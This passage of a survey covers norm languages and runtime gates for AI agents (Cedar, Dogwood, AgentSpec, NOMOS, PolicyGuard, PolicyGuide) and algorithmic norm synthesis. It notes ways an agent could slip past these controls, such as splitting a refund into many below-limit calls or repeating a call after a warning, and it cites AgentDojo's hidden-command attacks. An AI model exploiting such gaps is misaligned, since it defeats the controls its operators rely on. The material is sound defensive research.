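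2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, it allows the call.
3. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

The order in which developers write the rules makes no difference. Denial by default is also how InstAL works. Because a forbid rule always wins, a company can stop all its agents at once with a single rule that has no conditions, which AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends for emergencies:

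```
forbid(principal, action, resource);
```

This fixed priority settles a conflict that CLAN could only report, in which one rule permits an action and another forbids it. But permit rules do not restrict one another. If a second team adds a rule that permits all logged-in users to issue refunds, the $200 limit no longer applies, because the engine needs only one matching permit. A rule that forbids refunds of $200 or more would still apply, so a limit that must always hold belongs in a forbid rule.

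The rules also affect which tools the agent can see. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would always refuse, so an agent without access to refunds won't include the refund tool in its plans. The gateway doesn't send the rules themselves, so an agent with access to refunds may have no information about the $200 limit until the engine refuses a call.

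### Finding errors by logic

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. This makes it simple enough for a program called Cedar Analysis to translate the rules into logical formulas and check them without running them. AWS gives examples of the faults it detects:

- A permit rule requires a customer to be in the gold tier and the platinum tier at once. It can never apply, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or".
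- A rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it permits every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The first rule never has any effect.

The program can also compare two versions of a rule. In one example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. A developer then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition items used to be refused the discount and now gets it.

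AgentCore runs these checks when a developer attaches rules to a gateway and rejects the change if it finds an error. Cedar rules concern one request at a time, so Cedar Analysis, unlike CLAN, does not have to explore sequences of actions.

### What a single request leaves out

The same simplicity limits what Cedar can regulate. Given the same request and the same rules, the engine returns the same decision whatever the agent did before. An employee with the refund-agent role could therefore use an agent to issue ten refunds of $150, each within the limit, for a total of $1,500.

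For the same reason, the engine cannot enforce norms about order, such as requiring a supervisor's approval before a large refund, or norms about rate, such as allowing at most three refunds in five minutes. Duties to act are difficult for a different reason. If a company must pay a refund within five days and the agent does nothing, the engine has no tool call to evaluate.

### Dogwood and the history of a session

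In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about an agent's earlier actions. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and denial remains the default. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives this example, with comments added:

```
permit(principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"SellShares", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h                                // in the past hour
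    AgentCore::Action::"ApproveSale"::response{     // an approval call finished
      eventResource:   resource,
      input.stock:     context.input.stock,         // for the same stock
      input.shares:    context.input.shares,        // and the same number
      output.approved: true                         // and the answer was yes
    }
};
```

Names that start with "context" refer to the call being checked, and the others refer to the earlier event. If the agent got approval 40 minutes ago to sell 100 shares of a stock, it can sell 100 shares of that stock but not 150. The approval expires after an hour.

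The engine records a "request" event when the agent makes a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds, and an "error" when the tool fails or the engine refuses the call. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition from these events and puts the result in a field that Cedar can read, and Cedar makes the decision. The underlying logic is metric first-order temporal logic, which extends a logic of "always" and "eventually" with time limits and with variables for values such as an amount of money.

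The rule for selling shares has a gap. The word "formerly" only requires that an approval occurred, so one approval would cover any number of identical sales within the hour. A different operator, "since", makes an approval valid only once. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* applies it to bank transfers, with a completed balance check standing in for the approval. In abbreviated form, the condition is:

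```
!transfer_funds::response                   // no transfer has finished
  since within 1h
    get_account_balance::response           // since the last approval
```

Here is how it would apply to one session:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Approval | Transfers become possible |
| 9:05 | Transfer | Allowed, and it uses up the approval |
| 9:10 | Transfer | Refused |
| 9:20 | Approval | Transfers become possible again |
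| 10:30 | Transfer | Refused, because the approval is more than an hour old |

In the event calculus, a programmer would write this as a fluent called "approved" that becomes true after an approval and false after a transfer. Dogwood has no fluents, so the programmer has to describe the pattern of events directly in the condition.

### Adding up transfers

Dogwood can also count events and add up the values in them. One of AWS's rules forbids a transfer once the total over the last five minutes reaches 3,000:

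```
exists (total: Long). (
  sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
    formerly within 5m (
      transfer_funds::request{ input.amount: amt } && tp(t)
    )
  )
) == total && total >= 3000
```

The sum includes the current request. If an agent requests three transfers of 1,000, the engine allows the first two and refuses the third. The rule pairs each amount with the time of its request (t), so that two transfers of 1,000 count separately. The 2008 station program didn't do this, so it recorded a passenger's two fines of 10 euros as one.

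A rule that caps a total should add up requests rather than responses, because agents often make several calls in parallel. InfoQ describes three transfers of $2,000 that all arrive before any has finished, under a cap of $5,000. The sum of completed transfers is still zero at that point, so a rule that counted responses would allow all three. The sum of requests reaches $6,000 at the third transfer, and the engine refuses it.

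This choice has a side effect because requests include attempts that the engine refused, as AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. In the example with the limit of 3,000, the refused third transfer still counts towards the total. If the agent then tries to send only 500, the total is 3,500 and the engine refuses again, although just 2,000 has left the account.

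Other rules must check for earlier responses. AWS gives the example of a cool-down period, which forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule checked for requests instead, it would match the current one and block every transfer.

### The price of a memory

Cedar Analysis does not work on temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. One AWS example permits transfers only after a completed balance check, and another permits balance checks only after a completed transfer. Each rule is reasonable alone, but if a developer used them together with no other permits, neither tool could ever run. The developer would have to discover this kind of deadlock through testing.

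The engine also has to store events, and evaluation can take longer as the log grows. AgentCore limits this by allowing at most 25 temporal rules per engine, three temporal operators per rule and a window of 24 hours. The 24-hour window rules out a weekly spending cap. AgentCore also can't enforce a daily cap across all of a customer's sessions, because the history covers only one session. AWS describes per-session limits as a way to shape cooperative behaviour rather than a hard security control.

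Changing the norms also disrupts agents' work. If a developer adds or updates a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the open sessions governed by that engine, because their records no longer match the rules. The agent has to start again with an empty history and loses any approvals it had obtained. Companies that run Dogwood themselves must also make sure the event log is reliable, because their rules depend on it. According to InfoQ, the log's requirements include trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

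AWS acknowledges that Dogwood cannot express some rules. One would black out any Social Security number in a customer's dispute note before saving the note, but the engine can only refuse to store the note, not edit it. Another would require agents to act in the customer's best financial interest, but no recorded fact could settle whether they had done so. Dogwood also cannot express a ban on weekend transfers because it has no function for the day of the week.

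Duties to act are also missing, although InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Until then, a developer can make one action a condition of another. For example, a rule could forbid an agent to close a complaint until it has paid the refund. This works like an electronic institution that stops everything until an agent sends the required message. But if the agent never tries to close the complaint, the customer may never get the money.

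### AgentSpec: trigger, check and response

The languages from AWS answer a call with yes or no. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language whose rules can also change what the agent does next. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response, as in this example with comments added:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer               // before the agent transfers money
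check   !is_to_family_member   // if the recipient is not a relative
enforce user_inspection        // ask the user to confirm
end
```

A trigger can be an action that the agent is about to take, a change in the environment, or the end of the agent's task. The check consists of one or more conditions, all of which must be true for the rule to apply. There are four basic responses:

- **user_inspection** asks the user whether to go ahead.
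- **llm_self_examine** informs the language model that it is about to break a rule and has it plan a different action.
- **invoke_action** runs an action that the developer has chosen in advance.
- **stop** ends the task.

AgentSpec allows any action that no rule catches, so if a developer forgets a rule, the action it should have covered goes unregulated. Cedar denies by default, so the same mistake leaves the agent unable to do its job.

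AgentSpec is very flexible because its conditions are functions in ordinary program code, which can examine anything the agent has done so far. But this also puts much of the norm in code that a reader of the rule does not see and that a tool like Cedar Analysis could not check. The function is_to_family_member, for example, needs a list of relatives from somewhere.

### How well AgentSpec's rules worked

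Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. They do not name the language models behind their agents.

In the first test, an agent that writes and runs code received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The researchers wrote 25 rules and reviewed the flagged programs themselves to decide which could run. They report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of cases. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested fault. The researchers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run, about one in six, because they were harmless. In everyday use, each of these false alarms would have interrupted a user.

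The second test involved a household robot and ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and electric shock. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category when it had no rules, and none when it had 12 rules. One of these rules lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects that can safely get wet, such as houseplants, and this rule alone prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The rules slightly reduced the robot's success rate on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

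Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets. The results therefore show that the language can express rules against known dangers, but they are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has described.

The third test used Apollo, a software system for self-driving cars, in eight scenarios where it had broken traffic laws or failed to complete its journey. The car complied in every run with rules taken from earlier research. One rule sets safe distances for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. A gate that could only refuse commands would do little here, because a car that receives no new command keeps moving.

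Checking the rules' conditions adds little delay. It took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose tasks lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot. The delay is longer if a rule's response involves a person or another call to a language model.

### Obligations, deadlines, sanctions and powers

The new languages regulate agents that are much harder to predict than those of 2008, but they contain fewer kinds of norm than the classic ones:

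| Language | Obligation | Deadline | Sanction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPL | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a fact for other software to act on | No separate concept |
| Event calculus (NetBill) | Yes | Yes, through a timeout event | Yes, such as suspension | Yes |
| eFLINT | Yes, with a claimant | Through an outside event | Through further powers and duties | Yes |
| Cedar | No | Only for permissions, which can expire | No | Same as permission |
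| Dogwood | No | Only for permissions, which can expire | Partly, by refusing later calls | Same as permission |
| AgentSpec | Partly, at the end of a task | Only in the developer's own code | Partly, through its responses | No separate concept |

AgentSpec comes closest to expressing an obligation with its end-of-task trigger. If a support agent must file a report on every refund, a rule could check for a missing report when the agent finishes and file it automatically. This would satisfy a norm about states (the report must exist) but not one about actions (the agent must file it). The rule also has no effect if the agent never finishes.

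In Dogwood, the engine records a refused call as an error, so a rule can block a sensitive action after an earlier refusal, much as NetBill suspends a merchant that has sent too many unsolicited quotes. The block ends with the session, however, and the agent starts the next session with no recorded refusals.

Fines make little sense for most of these agents. A fine works on an agent that weighs it against other goals, as the delivery van does, or on an owner who has to pay it. A company that runs its own agent would be fining itself, so it has good reason to prefer a gate.

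The lack of a separate concept of power is a more serious gap. At the gateway, an agent without permission also has no power, because a refused call has no effect. This suits a company's own refund tool, but it is less suitable when agents from different companies contract with one another. Suppose a buyer's agent may spend up to $1,000 but accepts an offer of $1,200 through a channel that the gateway does not cover. Whether the buyer owes the money depends on whether the agent had the power to accept, just as the validity of the forbidden marriage depended on the priest's power to perform it. eFLINT or the event calculus could represent the acceptance as both forbidden and valid, while a Cedar rule can only establish that the gateway would have refused it.

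## Translating written rules into norm programs

A gateway can enforce a refund limit only after somebody has written it as a rule. The people who know a company's refund policy seldom know Cedar, so they have to explain the policy to developers who do, and the developers may misunderstand it. Kouvaras and colleagues describe the same bottleneck for the event calculus. Machine learning has been little help because it needs many examples that people have labelled, for instance as violations, and few such collections exist.

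Language models don't require such a collection, since their training data already includes both English and formal languages. AWS's AgentCore, for example, can draft Cedar rules from plain English. But a drafted rule can run without errors and still differ in meaning from the written policy.

### Describing a protocol to a language model

In Kouvaras and colleagues' method, genRTEC, a language model writes event calculus rules for RTEC. The user sends five kinds of prompt:

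| Prompt | Content | When the user sends it |
|---|---|---|
| R | RTEC's predicates and their meanings | Once |
| S | The syntax of rules, with worked examples | Once |
| E | The possible events, such as conceding a point | For each application |
| B | Background facts, if there are any | For each application |
| G | A description of one concept in English | For each concept |

The model gets no feedback on the rules it writes. Kouvaras and colleagues found that numbering the alternatives in a description helps the model write the right number of rules. When definitions are circular, so that a description mentions a concept the user has not yet defined, the model tends to write inconsistent rules unless the user tells it that the definition will follow.

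The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all three of which newer models have since superseded. Each model wrote rules five times for each of seven applications: NetBill, the committee vote, the debate protocol, ship monitoring, city transport, activities in surveillance video, and clinical guidelines. The hand-written programs for these applications have between 9 and 32 rules.

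To measure accuracy, the researchers ran the generated and hand-written programs on the same events and compared the intervals. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a program finds every correct interval and no wrong ones. They also scored how similar the rules themselves were, to estimate how much work a person would need to correct the generated ones.

In all six applications with event data, at least one model had a perfect or nearly perfect F1 score. Claude's score was perfect on NetBill, voting, transport and video, and nearly perfect on ships. GPT-5's score was perfect on the debate protocol. The clinical guidelines had no event data, but the generated rules were almost identical to the hand-written ones.

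The hand-written rules for five of the applications are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The debate result is stronger evidence because Kouvaras and colleagues wrote those rules themselves and kept them private. But no single model was best for every application, and the researchers could identify the best one only by comparing its output with a hand-written program, which a new user would not have.

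The descriptions were also unusually precise. One makes a concession effective "provided that (1) the concession is not objectionable, or (2) no agent objects". Writing a rule this precisely is already much of the work of formalising it.

### When "or" became "and"

Even with the numbered alternatives, Claude sometimes answered that description with this rule, here with comments added:

```
initiatedAt(premise(Protag, Q) = explicit, T) ←
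   happensAt(concede(Protag, Q), T),
   holdsAt(premise(Protag, Q) = unconfirmed, T),
   not holdsAt(objectionable(Protag, concede, Q) = true, T),  // not objectionable
   not happensAt(objected, T).                                // and nobody objects
```

All the conditions in an RTEC rule have to hold, so the last two lines mean "and". To express "or", the programmer writes two rules, each with only one of those lines. The concession then takes effect if either rule applies. The two versions disagree in half of the possible cases:

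| Is the concession objectionable? | Does anyone object? | Correct result | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| No | Yes | Takes effect | No effect |
| Yes | No | Takes effect | No effect |
| Yes | Yes | No effect | No effect |

Under the faulty rule, anyone could cancel a timely concession by objecting to it. The faulty program also ran faster than the correct one because fewer concessions succeeded, so it had fewer intervals to calculate.

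Kouvaras and colleagues found three other kinds of error. Models left out rules, such as the one that clears old votes, and gave fluents the wrong number of arguments, as when they added a merchant to NetBill's payment obligation. They also wrote unnecessary rules. GPT-5, for example, added one to end a motion's "proposed" status when voting begins, which RTEC does anyway.

The scores do not always reflect how serious an error is. The program with the extra merchant calculated the right intervals, but its F1 score fell considerably because the comparison could not match fluents with different arguments. The unnecessary rules lowered the similarity score but did no harm.

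### Rules from a university's policies

Real policies are not written as numbered alternatives. In Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, a language model translates the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology, which run to 81 pages. The system found 443 rules in them and tried to turn each into a formula of first-order logic with operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). "Students must register before classes begin" becomes:

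```
∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)))
```

The rule "Students must register before classes" can be written as the formula "For every x, if x is a student, x is obliged to register before classes." Software then turns the formula into a check on the university's records.

The model produced a well-formed formula for 351 of the rules, or 79%. The other 92 failed mostly because of their sentence structure. One sentence, for example, combines a permission for students to join a waiting list with an obligation on staff to serve them in a certain way. A person could split such a sentence in two before translating it.

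Kaewsawee and colleagues also looked for rules that first-order logic cannot express, such as rules about all rules of a certain kind. They found none. A program searched all 443 rules for typical patterns, and one author read the 92 failures. The result suggests the logic is adequate for this university, but the study covers only one institution and leaves out multi-step procedures.

A well-formed formula can still omit part of the rule. In one of the paper's examples, "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester" becomes an obligation to pay a fee, with no mention of semesters. A single payment on record would permanently satisfy the resulting check.

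The small model, Mistral 7B, also misclassified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, partly because "may" can express either permission or mere possibility. On a set of lease contracts it recognised almost no permissions, with an F1 score of 0.038, because leases often grant them with the words "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. Labelled examples are useful where they exist: on the university's rules, a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled rules from the university reached 90% accuracy, slightly better than the model's 87%.

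Giving the model a fixed vocabulary helps too. For 15 rules from the GDPR, it used the official name for a concept once when it could invent names, and 11 times when it had to choose from a list.

### A benchmark for following company policy

Most recent work on translating policies for language-model agents uses τ²-bench, a benchmark that Victor Barres and colleagues introduced in 2025. The agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and another language model plays the customer. The agent gets the company's policy in English and tools for looking up and changing data. Some tasks require the agent to make a change, and others to refuse one. To pass, it must leave the database in the right state and meet any further conditions on what it tells the customer.

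Because a company needs its agent to be reliable, each task runs several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, its score on that task is:

```
Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the score is the probability that k randomly chosen attempts all succeeded. With four attempts, Pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent completes every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would have a Pass^4 of about 66%.

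To enforce the airline policy, a norm interpreter would have to observe the conversation and earlier lookups as well as the tool calls. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, divided the policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on this context. For example, the agent must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking. The same tool call can therefore comply in one case and violate the policy in another, and a gate that examines only the call cannot tell which.

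### Compiling a policy into gates

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns such a policy into gates on tool calls. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, and only rules that win a majority vote survive.
3. Ordinary code checks the proposed rules and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
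4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the clause it came from.

The model cannot invent conditions. It chooses them from a vocabulary that a programmer has prepared, with code to evaluate each one. Here is one of the airline rules, with comments added:

```
type:       forbidden                    // refuse the call while the condition holds
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tools:      update_reservation_flights
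clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The other type of rule is a precondition, which blocks a call until a condition is met, such as the customer's confirmation. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed has no effect.

The checks in step 3 matter because the model can propose faulty rules. The shop's policy requires agents to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. Other proposed rules required the customer's approval for looking up a flight, or tested for information that the tool call does not contain.

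Yu and colleagues report such faults in 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped unstable proposals, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate experiment without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. The compiler checks each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

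A rule can also run as written but misstate the policy. Under one telecom policy, agents must check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The compiler instead banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue, the one situation where a request makes sense. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues replay old conversations and count how many calls a rule would have refused in those that succeeded. This rule would have refused 47 of the 49 calls.

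They tested the gates with an agent based on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, and measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among calls that change data | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, average | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed in every attempt | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

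The airline agent completed more tasks with the gate because a forbidden change usually ruins the final database, whereas a refusal lets the agent try something else. The improvement is statistically significant for success in two, three or four attempts, but not for the two airline measures in the table. The small losses in the shop could be due to chance. The airline agent also made fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353.

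In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved one of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, including one about where refunds may go. The compiler gives no warning when it misses a clause, and the gate then allows whatever the clause forbids.

Task completion fell much more on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide commands in material that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote some, including a rule that an agent may send messages only to recipients the user has named. In a workplace chat system, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but they also reduced the agent's success rate on harmless tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on a link or a name that it finds in a message, and the rules block this just as they block attacks. In banking, where users mostly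 name the recipient or have paid them before, success on harmless tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

### Leaving the policy in plain language

PolicyGuard uses a second language model, the verifier, to enforce the written policy without compiling it into rules. Before a tool call changes any data, the verifier reads the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for that tool. It then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. A language model writes the checklist from the policy in advance, but the policy takes precedence.

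Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard on the airline tasks with ToolGuard, which compiles the policy into Python code. These are the Pass^4 scores, with the same model as agent and verifier:

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every task that required a refusal, in all four attempts. ToolGuard blocked more than 70% of the calls that would have changed data, many of them legitimate, and as a result two of the agents did worse than with no check. But ToolGuard's code had no access to the conversation, so the comparison is weak evidence about gates like those of NOMOS, which can use the customer's messages.

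PolicyGuard barely helped the telecom agent, whose Pass^4 rose from 19.3% to 20.2%. Telecom support mostly involves following diagnostic steps in the right order, and only customers can take some of those steps, on their own phones. An agent can skip half of the steps without making a tool call that changes data, so the verifier has no such call to check.

To deal with this, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, compile part of the policy after all. A language model converts it into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault and confirming the repair. Before each of the agent's replies to the customer, a verifier model works out which steps the conversation has completed and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph. With GPT 5.4 as agent and verifier, the Pass^4 scores are:

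| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Mean | 41.6% | 46.2% | 61.6% |

The graph accounts for much of the telecom gain. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, PolicyGuide scored 67.5%, but only 35% when the verifier had the policy text instead of the graph. With the graph but no verifier, the agent scored 32.5%.

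PolicyGuide is weaker than PolicyGuard at blocking forbidden changes. It intercepts a forbidden change only once between two customer messages, so an agent can still make the change by ignoring the advice and immediately repeating the call. On the airline tasks that required a refusal, its Pass^4 was 91.7%, compared with PolicyGuard's 100%.

### Fixed rules or a fresh judgement each time

A compiled rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model may not. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 tool calls against the clauses their hand-written rules cover, and it disagreed with those rules on 77. In 30 of these cases, the model got a fact wrong. For instance, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The hand-written rules were clearly wrong in only 3 of the 77.

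Another 43 disagreements came from the policy's wording. The policy requires a "yes" before the agent changes a booking, but it leaves unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. The rules required a new confirmation for each change, while the model accepted one for all of them. If the rules also accepted one, the airline agent's violation rate without a gate would fall from 66.3% to 36.8%. As in eFLINT, somebody has to settle the interpretation before the program can apply it, and the compiled rule then applies it to every customer, even if it is wrong.

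Language models have the advantage on clauses that no fixed condition captures. The airline's agents must list the details of a change before they ask for confirmation, and must not give subjective recommendations. A verifier can at least try to judge whether an agent has listed the details. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their hand-written rules because they saw no way for a machine to check it. But verifiers can apply rules too literally. With Gemini, PolicyGuard rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not answered with the single word "yes".

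A NOMOS gate takes about 3 microseconds per decision. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard adds 13 seconds and about one US cent to each conversation, and PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents. A company with a million conversations a year would pay roughly $11,000 for PolicyGuard and $400,000 for PolicyGuide. When Yu and colleagues built their own verifier in the style of PolicyGuard, it completed about as many tasks as their gate, but conversations took 74% longer. However, the gate requires a programmer to write the vocabulary of conditions for each new domain.

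People can check compiled rules before the system goes live. NOMOS prints the source clause with each rule so that a policy's owner can compare the two, but errors are easy to miss. The basic-economy rule above is wrong. The airline's policy lets basic-economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, but the same tool handles cabin and flight changes, so the gate refuses legitimate upgrades. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing them with the compiled rules could not have revealed it. The researchers found it by reviewing individual refusals. Outsiders can inspect the published rules but cannot regenerate them, because the company behind NOMOS has not released the compiler.

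Plain-language translations still need checking. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard's checklist with the airline policy and found that it matched 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered 8 partly and missed one. The checklist also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. The verifier also has the original policy and may detect such errors, but nobody can predict whether it will. Kang and colleagues also checked PolicyGuide's graphs by hand.

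A system can use both approaches at the same checkpoint, as Kang and colleagues suggest. A refund limit depends only on an amount and a role, so a fixed rule can apply it identically every time with little computation. Whether a customer has really agreed to a change depends on the conversation, so a verifier's judgement may be worth the delay. If the fixed rule runs first, the verifier cannot approve a refund above the limit, however persuasive the customer is.

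## Norm synthesis: finding norms by algorithm

NOMOS and similar compilers need a written policy. In norm synthesis, the designer instead describes what the norms should achieve, and an algorithm searches for norms that achieve it. Sometimes the designer supplies a goal and a model of the system, which specifies what agents can do and what each action leads to. Sometimes the designer supplies only a test for recognising a conflict, such as a collision between two cars, and the algorithm learns by observing the agents.

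### Social laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagine a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. The robots could negotiate whenever two of them meet, but they might then have to negotiate at every step. If they all keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law.

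A social law can be safe but far too strict. One law, written by hand for robots on a square grid, makes every robot move constantly along a single route through all the squares. The robots never collide, even without sensors. But on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot may have to travel almost 10,000 squares to reach the square just behind it. A more flexible law uses one-way streets and rules of priority at junctions, and requires robots that can sense their neighbours. Under this law, on a large grid with few robots, a trip across the grid takes at most about three times as long as it would for a lone robot.

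To let a computer search for such laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in any state where φ is true. The designer lists the "focal states" that agents may need to move between, such as being at a particular workstation. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever legal actions the other agents take.

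In a corridor with no law, for example, a robot that drives forward may hit another. A law against all movement prevents collisions, but no robot can reach its destination. A law against driving on the left leaves each robot a way to reach its destination without a collision.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard because a prohibition can help agents in one place and obstruct them in another. In the proof, an agent has to complete a series of steps, with up to three possible actions at each. Every action has an opposite, and an action works only if the law forbids its opposite. If the law forbids B, the opposite of A, so that A works at step 1, the agent can't use B at step 5. With 30 pairs of opposites, there are about a billion ways to choose which action of each pair to forbid.

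The search has to run only once, before the robots start work, so a slow algorithm may be acceptable. The problem also becomes tractable if an agent's state divides into a few components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each one. When several laws are useful, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that restricts agents as little as possible.

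This approach needs a complete model of the agents, which is rarely available in an open system. It also assumes that all agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, obeying some of the laws may be irrational for them.

### From a collision to a norm

*Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presents IRON, a program that observes a running system and creates norms when it detects conflicts. IRON needs no model of the agents, but the designer supplies a function that detects conflicts, a grammar for norms, a function that determines when a norm applies, and thresholds for judging how well norms work.

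They tested IRON on a simulated traffic junction, where the conflicts are collisions. Each norm there depends on what a car sees in three cells: to its left, in front and to its right. The symbol > stands for a car heading to the observer's right, and a hyphen stands for an empty cell:

```
n1:  left(>) & front(>) & right(>)  →  obligation to stop
n2:  left(>) & front(>) & right(-)  →  obligation to stop
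n3:  left(>) & front(>)             →  obligation to stop
```

Suppose a car in the situation described by n2 drives on and collides with another. IRON compares the junction just before the collision with the junction at the moment of collision, and creates a norm, such as n2, to prevent a repeat. It relies on the principle that similar norms prevent similar conflicts.

IRON then observes what happens when cars obey or violate the norm, and calculates two scores. Effectiveness measures how well obeying the norm prevents collisions, and necessity measures how often violating it causes them. With the weights from the experiments, the formulas are:

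```
effectiveness = obeyed, no collision
                / (obeyed, no collision + 5 × obeyed, collision)

necessity     = 2 × violated, collision
                / (2 × violated, collision + violated, no collision)
```

If ten cars obey the norm and one has a collision, effectiveness is 9/14, or 0.64. If four cars violate it and three have collisions, necessity is 6/7, or 0.86. IRON combines each new score with the norm's earlier scores, so a single accident has limited influence.

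The necessity score depends entirely on cars that break the norm, so if every car obeyed, IRON could not distinguish a necessary norm from an unnecessary one.

When specific norms perform well for long enough, IRON replaces them with a general one. For example, n3 covers both n1 and n2, because it applies whatever is on the right. In the experiments, IRON merged specific norms only if both their scores stayed reliably at 0.6 or above. If either score stayed below 0.2, IRON deactivated the norm. When a general norm performs badly, IRON splits it into the specific norms it came from and keeps those that work.

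### Four norms for a junction

The simulated junction had two crossing roads on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Three cars entered at every time step, enough to fill between 41% and 48% of the road cells, and each followed a random route. In the main experiment, the cars ignored the norms 30% of the time. All 100 runs succeeded, meaning that IRON found a set of norms that prevented collisions among obedient cars and then stayed the same for 10,000 steps.

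In a typical run, the first collision occurred at step 13 and led to the first norm. IRON created its last new norm at step 3,215 and made its last merger at step 3,349, which left four norms:

| A car must stop if it sees | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car on the left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| cars on the left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| cars in front and on the right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
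| a car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm has a low necessity score because driving close behind another car seldom causes a collision, but IRON keeps the norm because such driving sometimes does cause one. Effectiveness stays below 1 because IRON cannot determine which norm was responsible for a collision, so it counts the collision against every norm involved.

The grammar allows 125 specific norms, or 216 including general ones. In this run IRON tried only 16. The first norm in the table covers 25 combinations of what may be in front and on the right, so IRON must have generalised without testing every case.

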